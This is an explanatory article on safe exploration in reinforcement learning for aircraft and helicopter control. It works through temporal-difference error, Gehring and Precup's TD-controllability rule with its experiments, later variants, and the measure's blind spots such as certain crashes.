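# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for flight control and other certified systems

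## What does it mean to explore safely when the system is an aircraft?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller takes an action, observes the result, receives a score for it, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total score. Nobody supplies the correct action in advance, so the controller has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences are uncertain.

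Reinforcement learning is attractive for flight control because it lets a controller adapt. Engineers usually fix a conventional controller's settings before flight, so the same settings must serve for steady hover, sudden upsets and gusts. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) makes this point about quadcopters and notes that the compromise often reduces performance. A controller that learns could do better in each condition, but it needs somewhere to learn.

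Safe exploration keeps a system within stated safety limits while it learns, not only afterwards. For an aircraft, the outermost limits form the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which it flies safely. The wing stalls below the low-speed edge of the envelope, and the structure may fail beyond the high-speed or high-load edge.

### An aircraft holding altitude

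In a simple example, a controller has to hold an aircraft at 3,000 metres in gusty air. Once a second it reads the *state* (altitude, vertical speed, pitch angle and airspeed) and picks an *action*, a small movement of the elevator, which is the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. After each second the controller receives a *reward* of minus one point for every 10 metres between the aircraft and its assigned altitude, so being 20 metres low gives a reward of −2.

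A single reward is a poor guide because a sharp pull-up can reduce the altitude error now but leave the aircraft slow and climbing through its target a few seconds later. The goal is therefore to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The *value function* gives the expected discounted sum from a state under a given policy. Q(s,a) gives the expected discounted sum if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An aircraft that stayed 20 metres low forever, receiving a reward of −2 each second, would have a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. A policy that brought it back to altitude would have a value closer to zero.

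As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, researchers often assume that the controller's observation reveals the full state of the environment, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. No aircraft fully meets this assumption. For example, a gust ten metres ahead of the nose will affect the next second of flight, but ordinary instruments don't detect it. The model treats such effects as chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.

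### The temporal-difference error

A controller could wait until the end of each flight, add up the rewards and correct its value estimates then. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker. It corrects an estimate after every step, using the reward just observed and the existing estimate for the next state, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts with methods that need the whole episode. The size of the correction depends on the TD error:

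δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The last term is the old prediction. The other two terms form a newer prediction, in which the observed reward replaces part of the estimate.

Suppose the aircraft is 20 metres low and the controller raises the nose slightly, an action whose value it estimates as Q(s,a) = −8. A second later the aircraft is only 10 metres low, so r = −1, and the controller's estimate for its next action is Q(s′,a′) = −5. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) − (−8) = 2.5, which is positive because the action turned out better than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the controller would raise its original estimate by a tenth of this error, from −8 to −7.75.

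The exact definition of δ varies with the algorithm, as *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2014) notes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the version for state values, r + γV(s′) − V(s). The formula above uses the action the controller actually takes next, as in the SARSA algorithm. Q-learning, another common algorithm, uses the highest-valued next action instead. Gehring and Precup's measure of predictability, TD-controllability, starts from the typical size of δ.

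### Why ordinary exploration endangers an aircraft

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the controller picks a random action on a fraction ε of steps and the action it estimates to be best on the rest. With ε = 0.1 and one decision a second, a controller holding altitude for an hour would make about 360 random elevator movements.

A standard classroom exercise shows how such a rule interacts with danger. A simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, loses one point per step and 100 points for a fall, and moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest route, right along the edge, and the walker keeps falling off because of the random moves. SARSA takes a longer route away from the edge because its estimates account for the random moves. In the grid a fall sends the walker back to the start, but García and Fernández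 (2014) warn in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that ε-greedy exploration of helicopter hovering may result in constant crashes. They also point out that, without prior knowledge, a random explorer has to visit a damaging state before it can label that state as damaging.

More refined methods direct exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for states and actions that the controller has rarely tried. One such algorithm, R-MAX, sets the bonus equal to the largest reward in the task. This suits a game, where novelty is informative and losing a life only means restarting. In an aircraft, a controller that holds altitude gathers nearly all its data close to level flight, so the bonus would pull the aircraft toward rarely visited states at the edges of its envelope, such as slow flight near the stall, overspeed and steep bank.

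In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced the difficulty of exploring safely to the assumption of ergodicity, which holds when some policy leads from any state to any other. This implies that every mistake is reversible, which is false for a helicopter that can crash, yet authors tend to present the assumption as a harmless technicality. As a contrast, Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter, who barely lifts off, sets down again, and stays low enough to land safely after a shutdown until the controls become familiar.

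Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety builds on that habit. An exploring policy is safe if, whenever the operator calls a halt, a return policy can bring the system back to its home state with at least a chosen probability. This makes safety a property of policies rather than individual states. Two pilots can make the same turn into a narrowing valley, but only the one who turns back while there is still room is following a safe policy. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every case. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which rules out some safe exploration.

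### Two kinds of uncertainty

An action can be hard to predict for two quite different reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Imagine that the aircraft takes off with its load further aft than on any earlier flight. The controller has no experience of how sharply the nose now responds to the elevator, but a series of small inputs in calm air would largely settle the matter. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, and turbulence is the obvious case. After ten thousand hours the controller may have an excellent estimate of how often gusts strike and how hard, and still have no means of predicting whether one will strike in the next second. (The boundary depends partly on the sensors. A forward-looking laser that measures the air ahead would turn some of that randomness into something the controller can learn about.)

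García and Fernández make much the same division without using the two terms. They separate states close to the learner's stored experience from those that are not, and they treat wind as the reason a helicopter can never repeat a trajectory exactly.

A controller can handle turbulence by keeping enough height and speed that a bad gust does no harm. Its own ignorance calls for careful tests and a way out that works whichever of its hypotheses is true. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which two models of the world are equally likely and both include a route home from a particular state, but the routes differ. Entering that state is unsafe because the learner cannot tell which route to take. Pilots face a similar problem in icing conditions. Recovering from a wing stall requires lowering the nose, whereas recovering from a tailplane stall caused by ice requires pulling back on the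 controls.

### Simulation, flight test and service

The harm a wrong action can do depends on where the controller explores. Exploration in simulation, during design, endangers no one, even if the controller stalls the simulated aircraft repeatedly. However, the policy can come to depend on features of the simulator that the real aircraft lacks, and the error then surfaces only in flight. Policies do transfer successfully to real hardware in some cases. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved a navigation policy from simulation to a small Crazyflie drone with no further training and report collision-free flights, though they acknowledge that their practical implementation does not satisfy every assumption of their safety theory. Learning from recorded flights is like simulation in that the controller never operates the real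 system during training.

In *supervised flight tests*, a failure can harm the aircraft, its crew and anyone underneath. The team chooses the airspace, altitude and weather, and a pilot or backup controller stands ready to take over. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a drone through a canyon under unknown external disturbances. Their framework estimated the disturbances during the flight and used the estimate to decide how much freedom to give the learning controller. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cites flight tests of online-learning control laws on a larger aircraft, in the CS-25 class, the European category for large aeroplanes.

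Exploration *in service* exposes passengers and people on the ground to risk from an experiment they never agreed to join. It also happens in whatever weather and traffic the aircraft encounters, with a crew that has other work to do. And it undermines the approval, since a controller that keeps learning drifts away from the one the certifying authority examined. But the main argument for letting a controller learn in service is that it meets conditions there that its designers did not foresee.

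### What "safe" means formally

Each of these settings requires researchers to specify what the controller must not do, and they do so in several ways that are not interchangeable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven, of which three matter most for an aircraft. All three can use a cost, separate from the reward, that equals 1 for each second outside the flight envelope and 0 otherwise. The limits below are lax to keep the arithmetic easy.

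| Meaning of "safe" | Condition on the policy | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | E[total cost in a flight] ≤ d | On average, at most 1 second per flight outside the envelope |
| Limit on the probability of violation | P[cost of 1 at any step] ≤ p | At most 1 flight in 50 leaves the envelope |
| No violation at any step | P[cost of 0] = 1 at every step | No flight leaves the envelope |

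Suppose that under policy A, 99 flights in 100 stay inside the envelope throughout, and the other spends 50 seconds outside it, which may well destroy the aircraft. The average is 0.5 seconds per flight, so the policy comfortably meets the limit on expected cost. It also meets the limit on probability, since only 1 flight in 100 leaves the envelope, but it fails the requirement of no violation. Now suppose that under policy B every flight spends exactly one second outside. The average of 1 second still meets the limit on expected cost, although every flight leaves the envelope. Averaging does not distinguish rare, long violations from frequent, short ones, and here policy A looks safer by that measure despite its potentially catastrophic violation.

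Limiting the expected cost also limits the probability of a violation, but the reverse does not hold. The chance of at least one violation in a flight cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is the expected number of violations. A designer who wants at most 1 flight in 50 to leave the envelope can therefore require an expected cost of at most 0.02 seconds. This test is sound but strict, since Policy A would fail it at 0.5 seconds despite meeting the probability limit. Mestres and colleagues likewise stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. The bound also assumes that all violations count equally, but many algorithms discount costs as they discount rewards. With a factor of 0.99 per second, a violation ten minutes into the flight carries a weight of about 0.0024, so a policy can meet a discounted limit with almost no protection against violations late in the flight.

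Under the strictest meaning, a claim that the aircraft will never violate a safety constraint depends on stated assumptions, such as a bound on the wind. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that there is nearly always a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence that breaks the system, and no controller can withstand gusts of unlimited strength. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* shows one way to justify a claim of no violations for a hovering quadcopter. The learner chooses only from a finite set of control laws, and the designers have certified in advance that each one keeps the aircraft inside a prescribed safe set if it starts there.

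*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant that sets a fixed limit on the total damage in any one run. A limit of zero gives the strict rule again. With a higher limit, the best policy has to keep track of the damage already done, much as a pilot has to count the minutes an engine has run at take-off power.

The remaining choice is when the condition must hold. Wachi and colleagues divide algorithms into those that aim for safety once learning has converged and those that also guarantee it during training. Methods built on cumulative cost usually belong to the first group. Their overview lists constrained policy optimization, a well-known example, as having no theoretical guarantee of safety at either stage. Castellano and colleagues warn that expectation-based methods typically comply only in the limit, after a possibly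 unbounded number of violations. Eventual compliance does not guarantee safety during exploration in a real aircraft.

Mestres and colleagues give a stronger guarantee. If training starts from a safe policy, every intermediate policy stays within a calculable margin of the limit with high probability. The chance of failure grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a one-in-a-million chance at each update becomes one in a thousand over a thousand updates. The bound applies to each policy's average cost or probability of violation over many flights, not to any particular flight. The method also needs a fresh batch of trial runs at every update to estimate how the policy compares with the limit.

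## How can temporal-difference error steer a controller toward predictable actions?

*Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013) proposes a way to explore cautiously that takes much less computation than the methods of Moldovan and Abbeel or Mestres and colleagues, but guarantees much less. The controller keeps a running average of the size of its value-prediction errors for each action in each state, and favors actions with a small average error. It needs no model because it reuses the temporal-difference (TD) error it already computes to learn.

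Gehring and Precup argue that a controller in a safety-critical task should seek out states where it can easily predict the effects of its actions, which reverses the usual bonus for novelty. They also argue that this can make learning more efficient. If the rewards in some region are highly random, repeated visits stop improving the value estimates there, and the noise may slow down learning as a whole.

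### Measuring predictability

The average TD error is no use as a measure of predictability, because it tends to zero as the value estimates become correct. An action whose TD error is +3 half the time and −3 the other half has an average error of zero, yet every prediction misses by 3. Gehring and Precup therefore average the size of the error and ignore its sign:

C(s,a) = −E[|δ|]

The expectation covers everything that can happen when the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. C is never positive. A value of zero means the prediction is always exact, and −4 means it misses by 4 reward points on average.

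Gehring and Precup call this quantity controllability, which can cause confusion in aviation because the term has a different meaning in control theory. There, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. TD-controllability concerns prediction, so a system can have one kind of controllability without the other. An aircraft in heavy turbulence may be fully controllable in the control-theory sense while its TD errors are large. If its elevator jams in calm air, the pilot loses control of pitch, but a controller that has learned that its elevator commands have no effect could predict the next second almost perfectly.

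The controller estimates C with an update much like the one for Q:

C(s,a) ← C(s,a) − α′(|δ| + C(s,a))

In the earlier example, the aircraft was 20 metres low and the controller raised the nose, producing a TD error of 2.5. If the current estimate of C for that action is −4 and α′ is 0.01, the new estimate is −4 − 0.01 × (2.5 − 4) = −3.985. The estimate moves slightly closer to zero because the TD error was smaller than usual.

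Gehring and Precup set the learning rate α′ lower than α, the rate for Q, so that the value estimates settle first, since errors measured against shifting predictions are noisier. In their grid and helicopter experiments, α′ is a tenth of α. Even so, a large TD error early in training can come from a poor value estimate as well as from a gust. As the estimates improve, C rises until only the randomness of the system keeps it below zero. C therefore reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at first, and ends up reflecting the aleatoric part.

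Learning C adds little computation. If the controller stores its values in a table, it updates one more entry at each step. For large problems, it represents the state by a list of features and computes Q as a weighted sum of them. C then needs a second set of weights of the same size, so the added computation grows in proportion to the number of features. Gehring and Precup contrast this with methods that build a model of the environment, where computation grows with the square of that number. Their helicopter task uses 4,608 features, and the square of that is about 21 million.

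The method uses the absolute error instead of the squared error because TD errors are noisy, and squaring lets a few outliers dominate the average. Suppose nine errors have size 1 and a tenth has size 20. The mean absolute error is 2.9 and the mean squared error is 40.9. If the outlier doubles to 40, the means rise to 4.9 and 160.9. The mean absolute error is therefore easier to estimate, but it gives less weight to rare large errors, which may matter most for an aircraft.

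### Choosing an action

At each step the controller picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + ωC(s,a)

The weight ω sets how much expected reward the controller will give up for predictability. Suppose one action has a Q value of 10 and a mean absolute error of 4, while another has a Q value of 9 and a mean absolute error of 1. Their scores are 10 − 4ω and 9 − ω, so the controller takes the first action when ω is below 1/3 and the second when ω is above 1/3. At ω = 0.5, for example, the scores are 8 and 8.5.

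At any fixed ω, a large enough difference in Q values can outweigh C. If the first action had a Q value of 14 instead of 10, the controller would keep choosing it until ω exceeded 5/3. In this sense, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class the method as a bias in exploration, one that satisfies neither a hard constraint nor a limit on the probability of violation. It meets none of the three formal meanings of "safe" set out earlier. Gehring and Precup also combined the rule with ε-greedy exploration in their experiments, and the random moves in that combination ignore C.

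C directly affects only the choice of action. It does not appear in the TD error or in the update for Q, so Q remains a prediction of reward with no penalty for uncertainty. García and Fernández count this as an advantage over methods that build risk into the objective, which lose the true long-term value of an action. C still affects Q indirectly when the controller learns with SARSA, as it did in the grid and the helicopter task, because SARSA estimates the value of the policy in use, and C makes that policy cautious. If an operator set ω to zero after training, the values would be accurate for the cautious policy, and the controller would need more experience to learn the values of a bolder one.

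Ring and Schaul used a precursor of this arithmetic in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2011). They divided a task among several simple learners, each of which predicted the value of an action and the size of its own TD error. The system subtracted the predicted error from the predicted value and followed the learner with the highest result, which amounts to setting ω to 1. Each learner was accurate in only part of the task, and the subtraction kept it from being selected because of wild overestimates elsewhere, a purpose unrelated to safety. Gehring and Precup cite this work and describe their own step as using the measure to bias the choice of actions.

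### What converges, and when

Gehring and Precup claim that if a controller's policy stays fixed, Q converges to the correct values and C to the true mean absolute error. They extend this claim to values computed from features. They outline the argument, which treats Q and C as two estimates learning at different speeds, but omit the full analysis.

A controller's policy changes as it learns to fly, which adds two further conditions. The policy must change smoothly and slowly compared with the estimates, and the influence of C must fade over time if the controller is to end with the best policy. Gehring and Precup, who state these conditions, regard a scheme that meets them as impractical and kept ω constant in their experiments, so the convergence claim does not cover the results below. The claim also concerns only the long-run accuracy of the estimates, not safety during learning.

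### A grid with noisy patches

The first experiment used a grid of 18 by 18 cells with a fixed goal. The learner started in a random cell and moved up, down, left or right. Each step from an ordinary cell earned a reward of −1, and an attempt to leave the grid earned −10. Several rectangular patches were called "slippery" because a step out of them earned a random reward between −12 and +10, though moves there still worked as intended. An episode ended at the goal or after 150 steps. Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each and compared their rule with ordinary SARSA. Under both methods, the learner moved at random a tenth of the time.

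The estimates of C correctly identified the slippery patches. A reward spread evenly over a 22-point range differs from its mean by 5.5 on average, so C should settle near −5.5 in a slippery cell and close to zero elsewhere. The controller that used C learned faster, and its returns varied less. Intermediate values of ω gave the most consistent results at every learning rate tested.

The average of −12 and +10 is −1, the same as the reward for a step from an ordinary cell. Crossing a patch is therefore no worse on average than going around it, so the experiment tests whether the controller avoids noise, not whether it avoids greater expected harm. Avoiding the patches does spare the learner an occasional loss of 12 points, which matters if a single bad step can do damage. But the grid has no equivalent of an aircraft straying toward a stall, where the outcome is both worse on average and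 more variable.

The grid also shows a limitation of C, which covers only the next step. The step into the slippery patch earns the usual −1, and the random reward arrives only when the learner leaves a slippery cell. The learner can therefore get only an indirect warning before it enters. The random rewards keep disturbing the value estimates inside the patch, and those estimates are used to compute the TD errors of neighbouring cells.

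### Two paths that differ only in what the learner can see

In the second experiment Gehring and Precup used a version of C that looks further ahead. Its update adds a discounted share of the next step's C:

C(s,a) ← C(s,a) − α′(C(s,a) + |δ| − γ₂C(s′,a′))

With this change, C estimates the discounted sum of future absolute errors, using a second discount factor, γ₂. An action with a small immediate error now gets a low score itself if it leads to states where errors are large. García and Fernández credit the method with detecting long-term risk, which describes the look-ahead version better than the original definition.

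The task had two equally long routes to a goal, and the learner lost 1 point per step. Several places along the routes looked identical to the learner, but one route had a place that looked unique. This is roughly like choosing between two equally long flight routes, one of which passes over a radio beacon. Nothing in the task was random, but the TD errors persisted because a single observation stood for several places at different distances from the goal, so one value estimate could not be right for all of them.

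The controller that used C settled on the recognisable route sooner, both with and without eligibility traces, which also apply each TD error to the preceding steps. In a variant of the task, a weight of ω = 0.5 worked better than no weight, but a very large weight slowed learning because the controller explored too little. Gehring and Precup consider the result promising for robots that have only noisy observations. The result also shows that C is affected by gaps in what the controller can observe, even when the world is perfectly regular.

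### A simulated helicopter

The third experiment is the closest to flight control. The controller had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering over a point while random winds pushed it about. The helicopter's state had twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. Four controls set the power of the main and tail rotors and the tilt of the main rotor. Gehring and Precup allowed four settings for each control, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible actions. The controller lost points in proportion to the helicopter's distance from the hover point. It also took a penalty if the helicopter crashed or drifted away, and the earlier this happened, the larger the penalty.

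They tuned the learning rate and the features for ordinary SARSA (ω = 0) and kept those settings for the versions that used C. This favours the baseline, so the comparison is fairly strict. They ran each version 50 times independently.

Both versions with ω above zero kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer than the baseline. The more aggressive version, with ω = 50, improved drastically early in learning, but then became too cautious, explored too little and finished with a suboptimal policy. At that weight, one extra point of typical error outweighs 50 points of expected reward. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω slowly during training so the controller can shift toward the best policy.

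Their explanation for the gain is that one bad action can crash a helicopter, whereas keeping it in the air takes many good ones. The controller also learns little from a crash, since it may have flown perfectly until its last move, or may have erred much earlier and then done everything right in a failed recovery. A cautious controller survives longer and so gets more practice. It can also put off an unfamiliar action and try it later, because many sequences of actions lead back to the same situation.

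This is the best evidence for the method in flight, but it is limited in several ways:

- The reported outcome is flight time. Episodes ended when the helicopter crashed or drifted away, so a longer average flight means that failures came later, not that they stopped. Gehring and Precup give no count of crashes during training.
- The controller still acted at random on one step in twenty.
- Each control could range from −1 to 1, but the permitted settings went no further than ±0.25. The designers had already ruled out the most violent inputs, for the baseline as well as for the cautious versions.
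- The features divided up each of the twelve variables separately (12 × 96 × 4 = 4,608). For any given action, the value estimate was therefore a sum of twelve separate contributions, and it could not represent a bank angle that is harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. Some of the TD error must have come from this simplification and not from the wind.
- The only comparison was with ordinary SARSA. The experiment does not show how the rule would fare against other methods of safe exploration.

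García and Fernández identify a more basic weakness. The controller has to learn C from experience, so C offers no protection in the first stages of learning, when a real helicopter would be most at risk. Starting C at zero for every action can add to the risk, because an untried action then appears perfectly predictable, and the rule favours it over familiar actions until it has produced some errors. They address the weakness by adding a teacher that takes over in unfamiliar states or when the estimated risk crosses a threshold.

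### Later work

Few researchers have taken up steering toward low TD error. Gehring and Precup noted that a designer could just as well encourage visits to less predictable states, and several later methods do so. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) rewards large absolute TD errors, and Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2022), in *A Robust Exploration Strategy in Reinforcement Learning Based on Temporal Difference Error*, start from the principle that a learner should explore more when its TD error is high. *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) cites Gehring and Precup but uses Gaussian process estimation instead. No one appears to have independently repeated the helicopter experiment.

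The main successor, *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), came from Precup's own group and applied the measure to controllers that learn *options*, which are short sub-policies with their own start and end conditions. For an aircraft, "descend to 3,000 metres" could be an option made up of many elevator movements. *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) revised the derivation and changed some of the experiments.

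Their version differs from the original in three ways. First, they use the squared TD error, citing work by Sherstan and others that uses squared TD errors to estimate the variance of the total reward, a common measure of risk. The disadvantage is that the weight, ψ, then depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, Q grows tenfold and the squared error a hundredfold, so ψ must be divided by ten to keep the same balance. With absolute errors, ω could stay the same.

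Second, they put the penalty into the objective that the policy maximises, so it shapes the final policy directly, whereas Gehring and Precup used it only to choose actions.

Third, the penalty applies only to the state and option in which an episode begins. Jain and colleagues argue that the TD error at the start also reflects later variation, because the value estimates change as rewards come in, and they leave extending the penalty to the whole trajectory for future work. In their grid experiment, the learner started in random cells, so nearly every cell was the starting point of some episode. An aircraft begins almost every flight on a runway, so a penalty on the first step would give much weaker guidance about the approach to landing.

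The grid had four rooms and a patch of "frozen" cells with random rewards. The learner with the penalty visited the frozen cells less often, and its returns varied less. A second test in the 2021 paper replaced the grid with a continuous square containing a puddle and gave similar results. In both tasks the random rewards had the same average as the ordinary ones, so these experiments share the limitation of Gehring and Precup's grid.

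Two other tests involve real failure. In the 2018 paper, Jain and colleagues had the controller balance a pole on a moving cart, where a bad action can topple it. Over 50 trials, a weight of 0.25 reduced the variance of the return and sped up learning. Both papers report scores on three Atari games in which enemies can kill the player. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

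| Weight ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

In each of the three games, at least one weight beats the baseline, but no single weight does so in all three. A designer would have to find the right value by trial, which is hard to do safely on an aircraft. Too high a weight can also severely hurt performance. In Qbert, a weight of 0.25 produced the most consistent scores but also by far the worst. The number of training runs is also unclear, because the two papers print identical scores but the first describes them as averages over 100 games and the second as averages over five separate runs of 100 games each.

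The two proposals also differ in how the weight should change during training. Jain and colleagues propose starting with a small ψ, so that the learner explores freely, and raising it later. Gehring and Precup propose starting with a large ω and lowering it. In a game, the first schedule means losing a few lives, but on an aircraft it would remove most of the caution when the controller has learned least. The second therefore suits flight better, provided that C already holds useful estimates when training begins.

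## What does temporal-difference error measure, and what can it not see?

Gehring and Precup's rule treats a large TD error as a warning. The error is easiest to interpret when conditions stay the same throughout training, with one aircraft, one set of sensors and the same mix of weather. Even then it can mislead, because the TD error can be zero when a crash is certain.

### Ignorance and randomness in one number

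Write Y for the one-step target r + γQ(s′,a′), so that δ = Y − Q(s,a). For a given action in a given state, and with the value estimates held still, Q(s,a) is a fixed number, while Y varies with the gusts. Let m be the average of Y. Then

δ = (m − Q(s,a)) + (Y − m)

The first bracket is the *Bellman error*, the part of the TD error that is the same every time. The second bracket averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes when both sides are squared and averaged:

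E[δ²] = (m − Q(s,a))² + Var(Y)

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives this split. It identifies the squared Bellman error with epistemic uncertainty and the variance of the target with aleatoric uncertainty. Learning reduces only the squared Bellman error.

In the running example, the aircraft was 20 metres low, the controller estimated the value of raising the nose at −8, and the target was −5.5. Suppose the target is −5.5 only half the time. The other half, a gust leaves the aircraft 23 metres low in a state with an estimated value of −8, so the target is −2.3 + 0.9 × (−8) = −9.5. The average target is −7.5, and the TD error is either +2.5 or −1.5. The mean squared error is 4.25, of which 0.25 comes from the wrong estimate and 4 from the gusts. If the controller corrects its estimate to −7.5, the errors become +2 and −2, and their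 mean square falls only to 4.

TD-controllability, C, uses the absolute error, which doesn't split as neatly as the squared error. The mean absolute error is at least the size of the Bellman error and at most the square root of E[δ²]. In the example it is 2 both before and after the correction, so C stays at −2 even though the estimate goes from wrong to right.

The variance of the target depends on the controller's own estimates as well as the weather, because Y contains Q(s′,a′). If the controller has not yet learned that a slow state is worse than a fast one, a gust that slows the aircraft by 10 knots adds nothing to the variance. This dependence also means that training Q by minimising the squared TD error directly is a mistake, because the learner can reduce its loss by choosing values that vary less from state to state. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation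 in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a random walk over five states in which this produces wrong values even though the learner has a table entry for every state.

The variance left after learning is still useful for estimating the risk of the whole flight. *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) shows that the variance of the total reward is a discounted sum of future squared TD errors, with γ² as the discount. If every step contributed 4, as in the example, then with γ = 0.9 the variance would be 4/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 21, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a single step.

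Carrasco-Davis and colleagues show that randomness dominates TD error in a task with five options that all give an average reward of 2 but differ in how much the reward varies. Their learner stored past results and chose which to learn from again. When it chose by absolute TD error, it kept replaying results from the noisiest option, and its estimates improved more slowly than when it favoured options it had sampled less. Replacing TD error with a measure based on the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty gave a higher median score across 57 Atari games. Replaying old data poses no danger, but the same problem affects a controller that uses TD error to choose its actions.

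Neural networks make the term "TD error" ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares the gap between target and prediction, which is δ above, with the change an update makes to the prediction, divided by the learning rate. The two are equal if the controller keeps its values in a table. If it computes them as a weighted sum of features, the second equals the first multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. In experiments with a pendulum and the game Breakout, the difference between the two quantities grew with more complex networks and shrank as learning converged. A designer who moves C from a table to a network therefore has to specify which quantity C averages, and the choice matters most early in training.

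### An untried action looks perfectly predictable

Gehring and Precup give no starting value for C, and zero is the obvious default. Suppose a familiar elevator movement has a Q value of −6 and a mean absolute error of 2, while an untried hard push starts with a Q value of −7 and a C of 0. At ω = 1 the scores are −8 for the familiar movement and −7 for the hard push, so the controller chooses the hard push.

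Experience corrects this slowly. If the push has a true mean absolute error of 5 and its Q value stays at −7, the controller has to push about 110 times in that state before the familiar movement regains the higher score, at the learning rate used in the helicopter experiment (0.002). If the push is harmful, its Q value will also fall, and it will fall faster because Q's learning rate is ten times that of C. In that case, ordinary value learning stops the controller after some harm has occurred.

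The problem is worse in tasks that give only penalties, such as holding altitude. If Q also starts at zero, an untried action scores zero, which is higher than the score of any action that has already been penalized. This is true at every ω, so a rule meant to be cautious would try every action at least once. Sharing features between states helps only a little, because Gehring and Precup's version keeps a separate set of weights for each action. A controller with 256 actions therefore has to learn separately for each one that an unfamiliar action can be unpredictable.

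The remedy is to start C well below zero, so that the controller treats untried actions as unpredictable until it has data on them. But it may then avoid those actions and never collect the data.

### A certain crash has no TD error

C records how much outcomes vary and ignores how bad they are. Take a low-level dive that always ends in the ground. Once the controller has learned its value of −100, the prediction is exact and C is zero. The alternative is to fly on through turbulence, which is safe but noisy, with a value of −10 and a mean absolute error of 5. The scores are

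- crash: −100 + ω × 0 = −100
- fly on: −10 − 5ω

They are equal at ω = 18, and the controller dives when ω is higher. In general, this threshold is the difference in value divided by the difference in mean absolute error, here 90/5.

Gehring and Precup observe that the mean absolute error reaches zero only in a deterministic environment, where they consider the exploration problem moot because one sample of each action is enough. But a random environment can still contain actions whose outcomes are certain, and for an aircraft, hitting the ground is one of the more predictable outcomes.

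A designer can move the tipping point by changing the crash penalty, and a penalty of −1,000 raises it to 198. The cautious controllers in the helicopter experiment outlasted the baseline even with weights up to 50, presumably because the penalties were large enough or the crashes unpredictable enough. But a safe ω depends on the values and errors in every state, which the designer doesn't know before training.

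The look-ahead version of C adds up future errors, which sharply lowers the tipping point. If every later step through the turbulence also has a mean absolute error of 5 and γ₂ is 0.9, the errors sum to 50. The crash ends the episode and has no later errors, so it becomes the preferred action once ω exceeds 1.8. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* describes the opposite problem. A learner rewarded for the sum of its absolute errors has a reason to avoid ending the episode, because each extra step adds reward. The paper's method maximizes the largest single discounted error along a path instead of the sum. Penalizing the largest error instead of the sum would stop the turbulence errors from accumulating, but a crash that was certain to happen would still score zero.

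### Errors in successive values can cancel

TD error compares one estimate with another, so two estimates that are wrong in the same direction can agree. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, make this precise. Call the gap between an estimate and the true value the *value error*, Δ. Apart from its sign, the Bellman error is then

Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s′,a′)]

If every value estimate is too high by the same amount c, the Bellman error has a magnitude of only (1 − γ)c. Suppose an aircraft stays 20 metres low forever and receives a reward of −2 at each step. With γ = 0.9, the true value is −20. If the controller estimates it as −10, the TD error at each step is −2 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = −1, which is a tenth the size of the actual error in the estimate.

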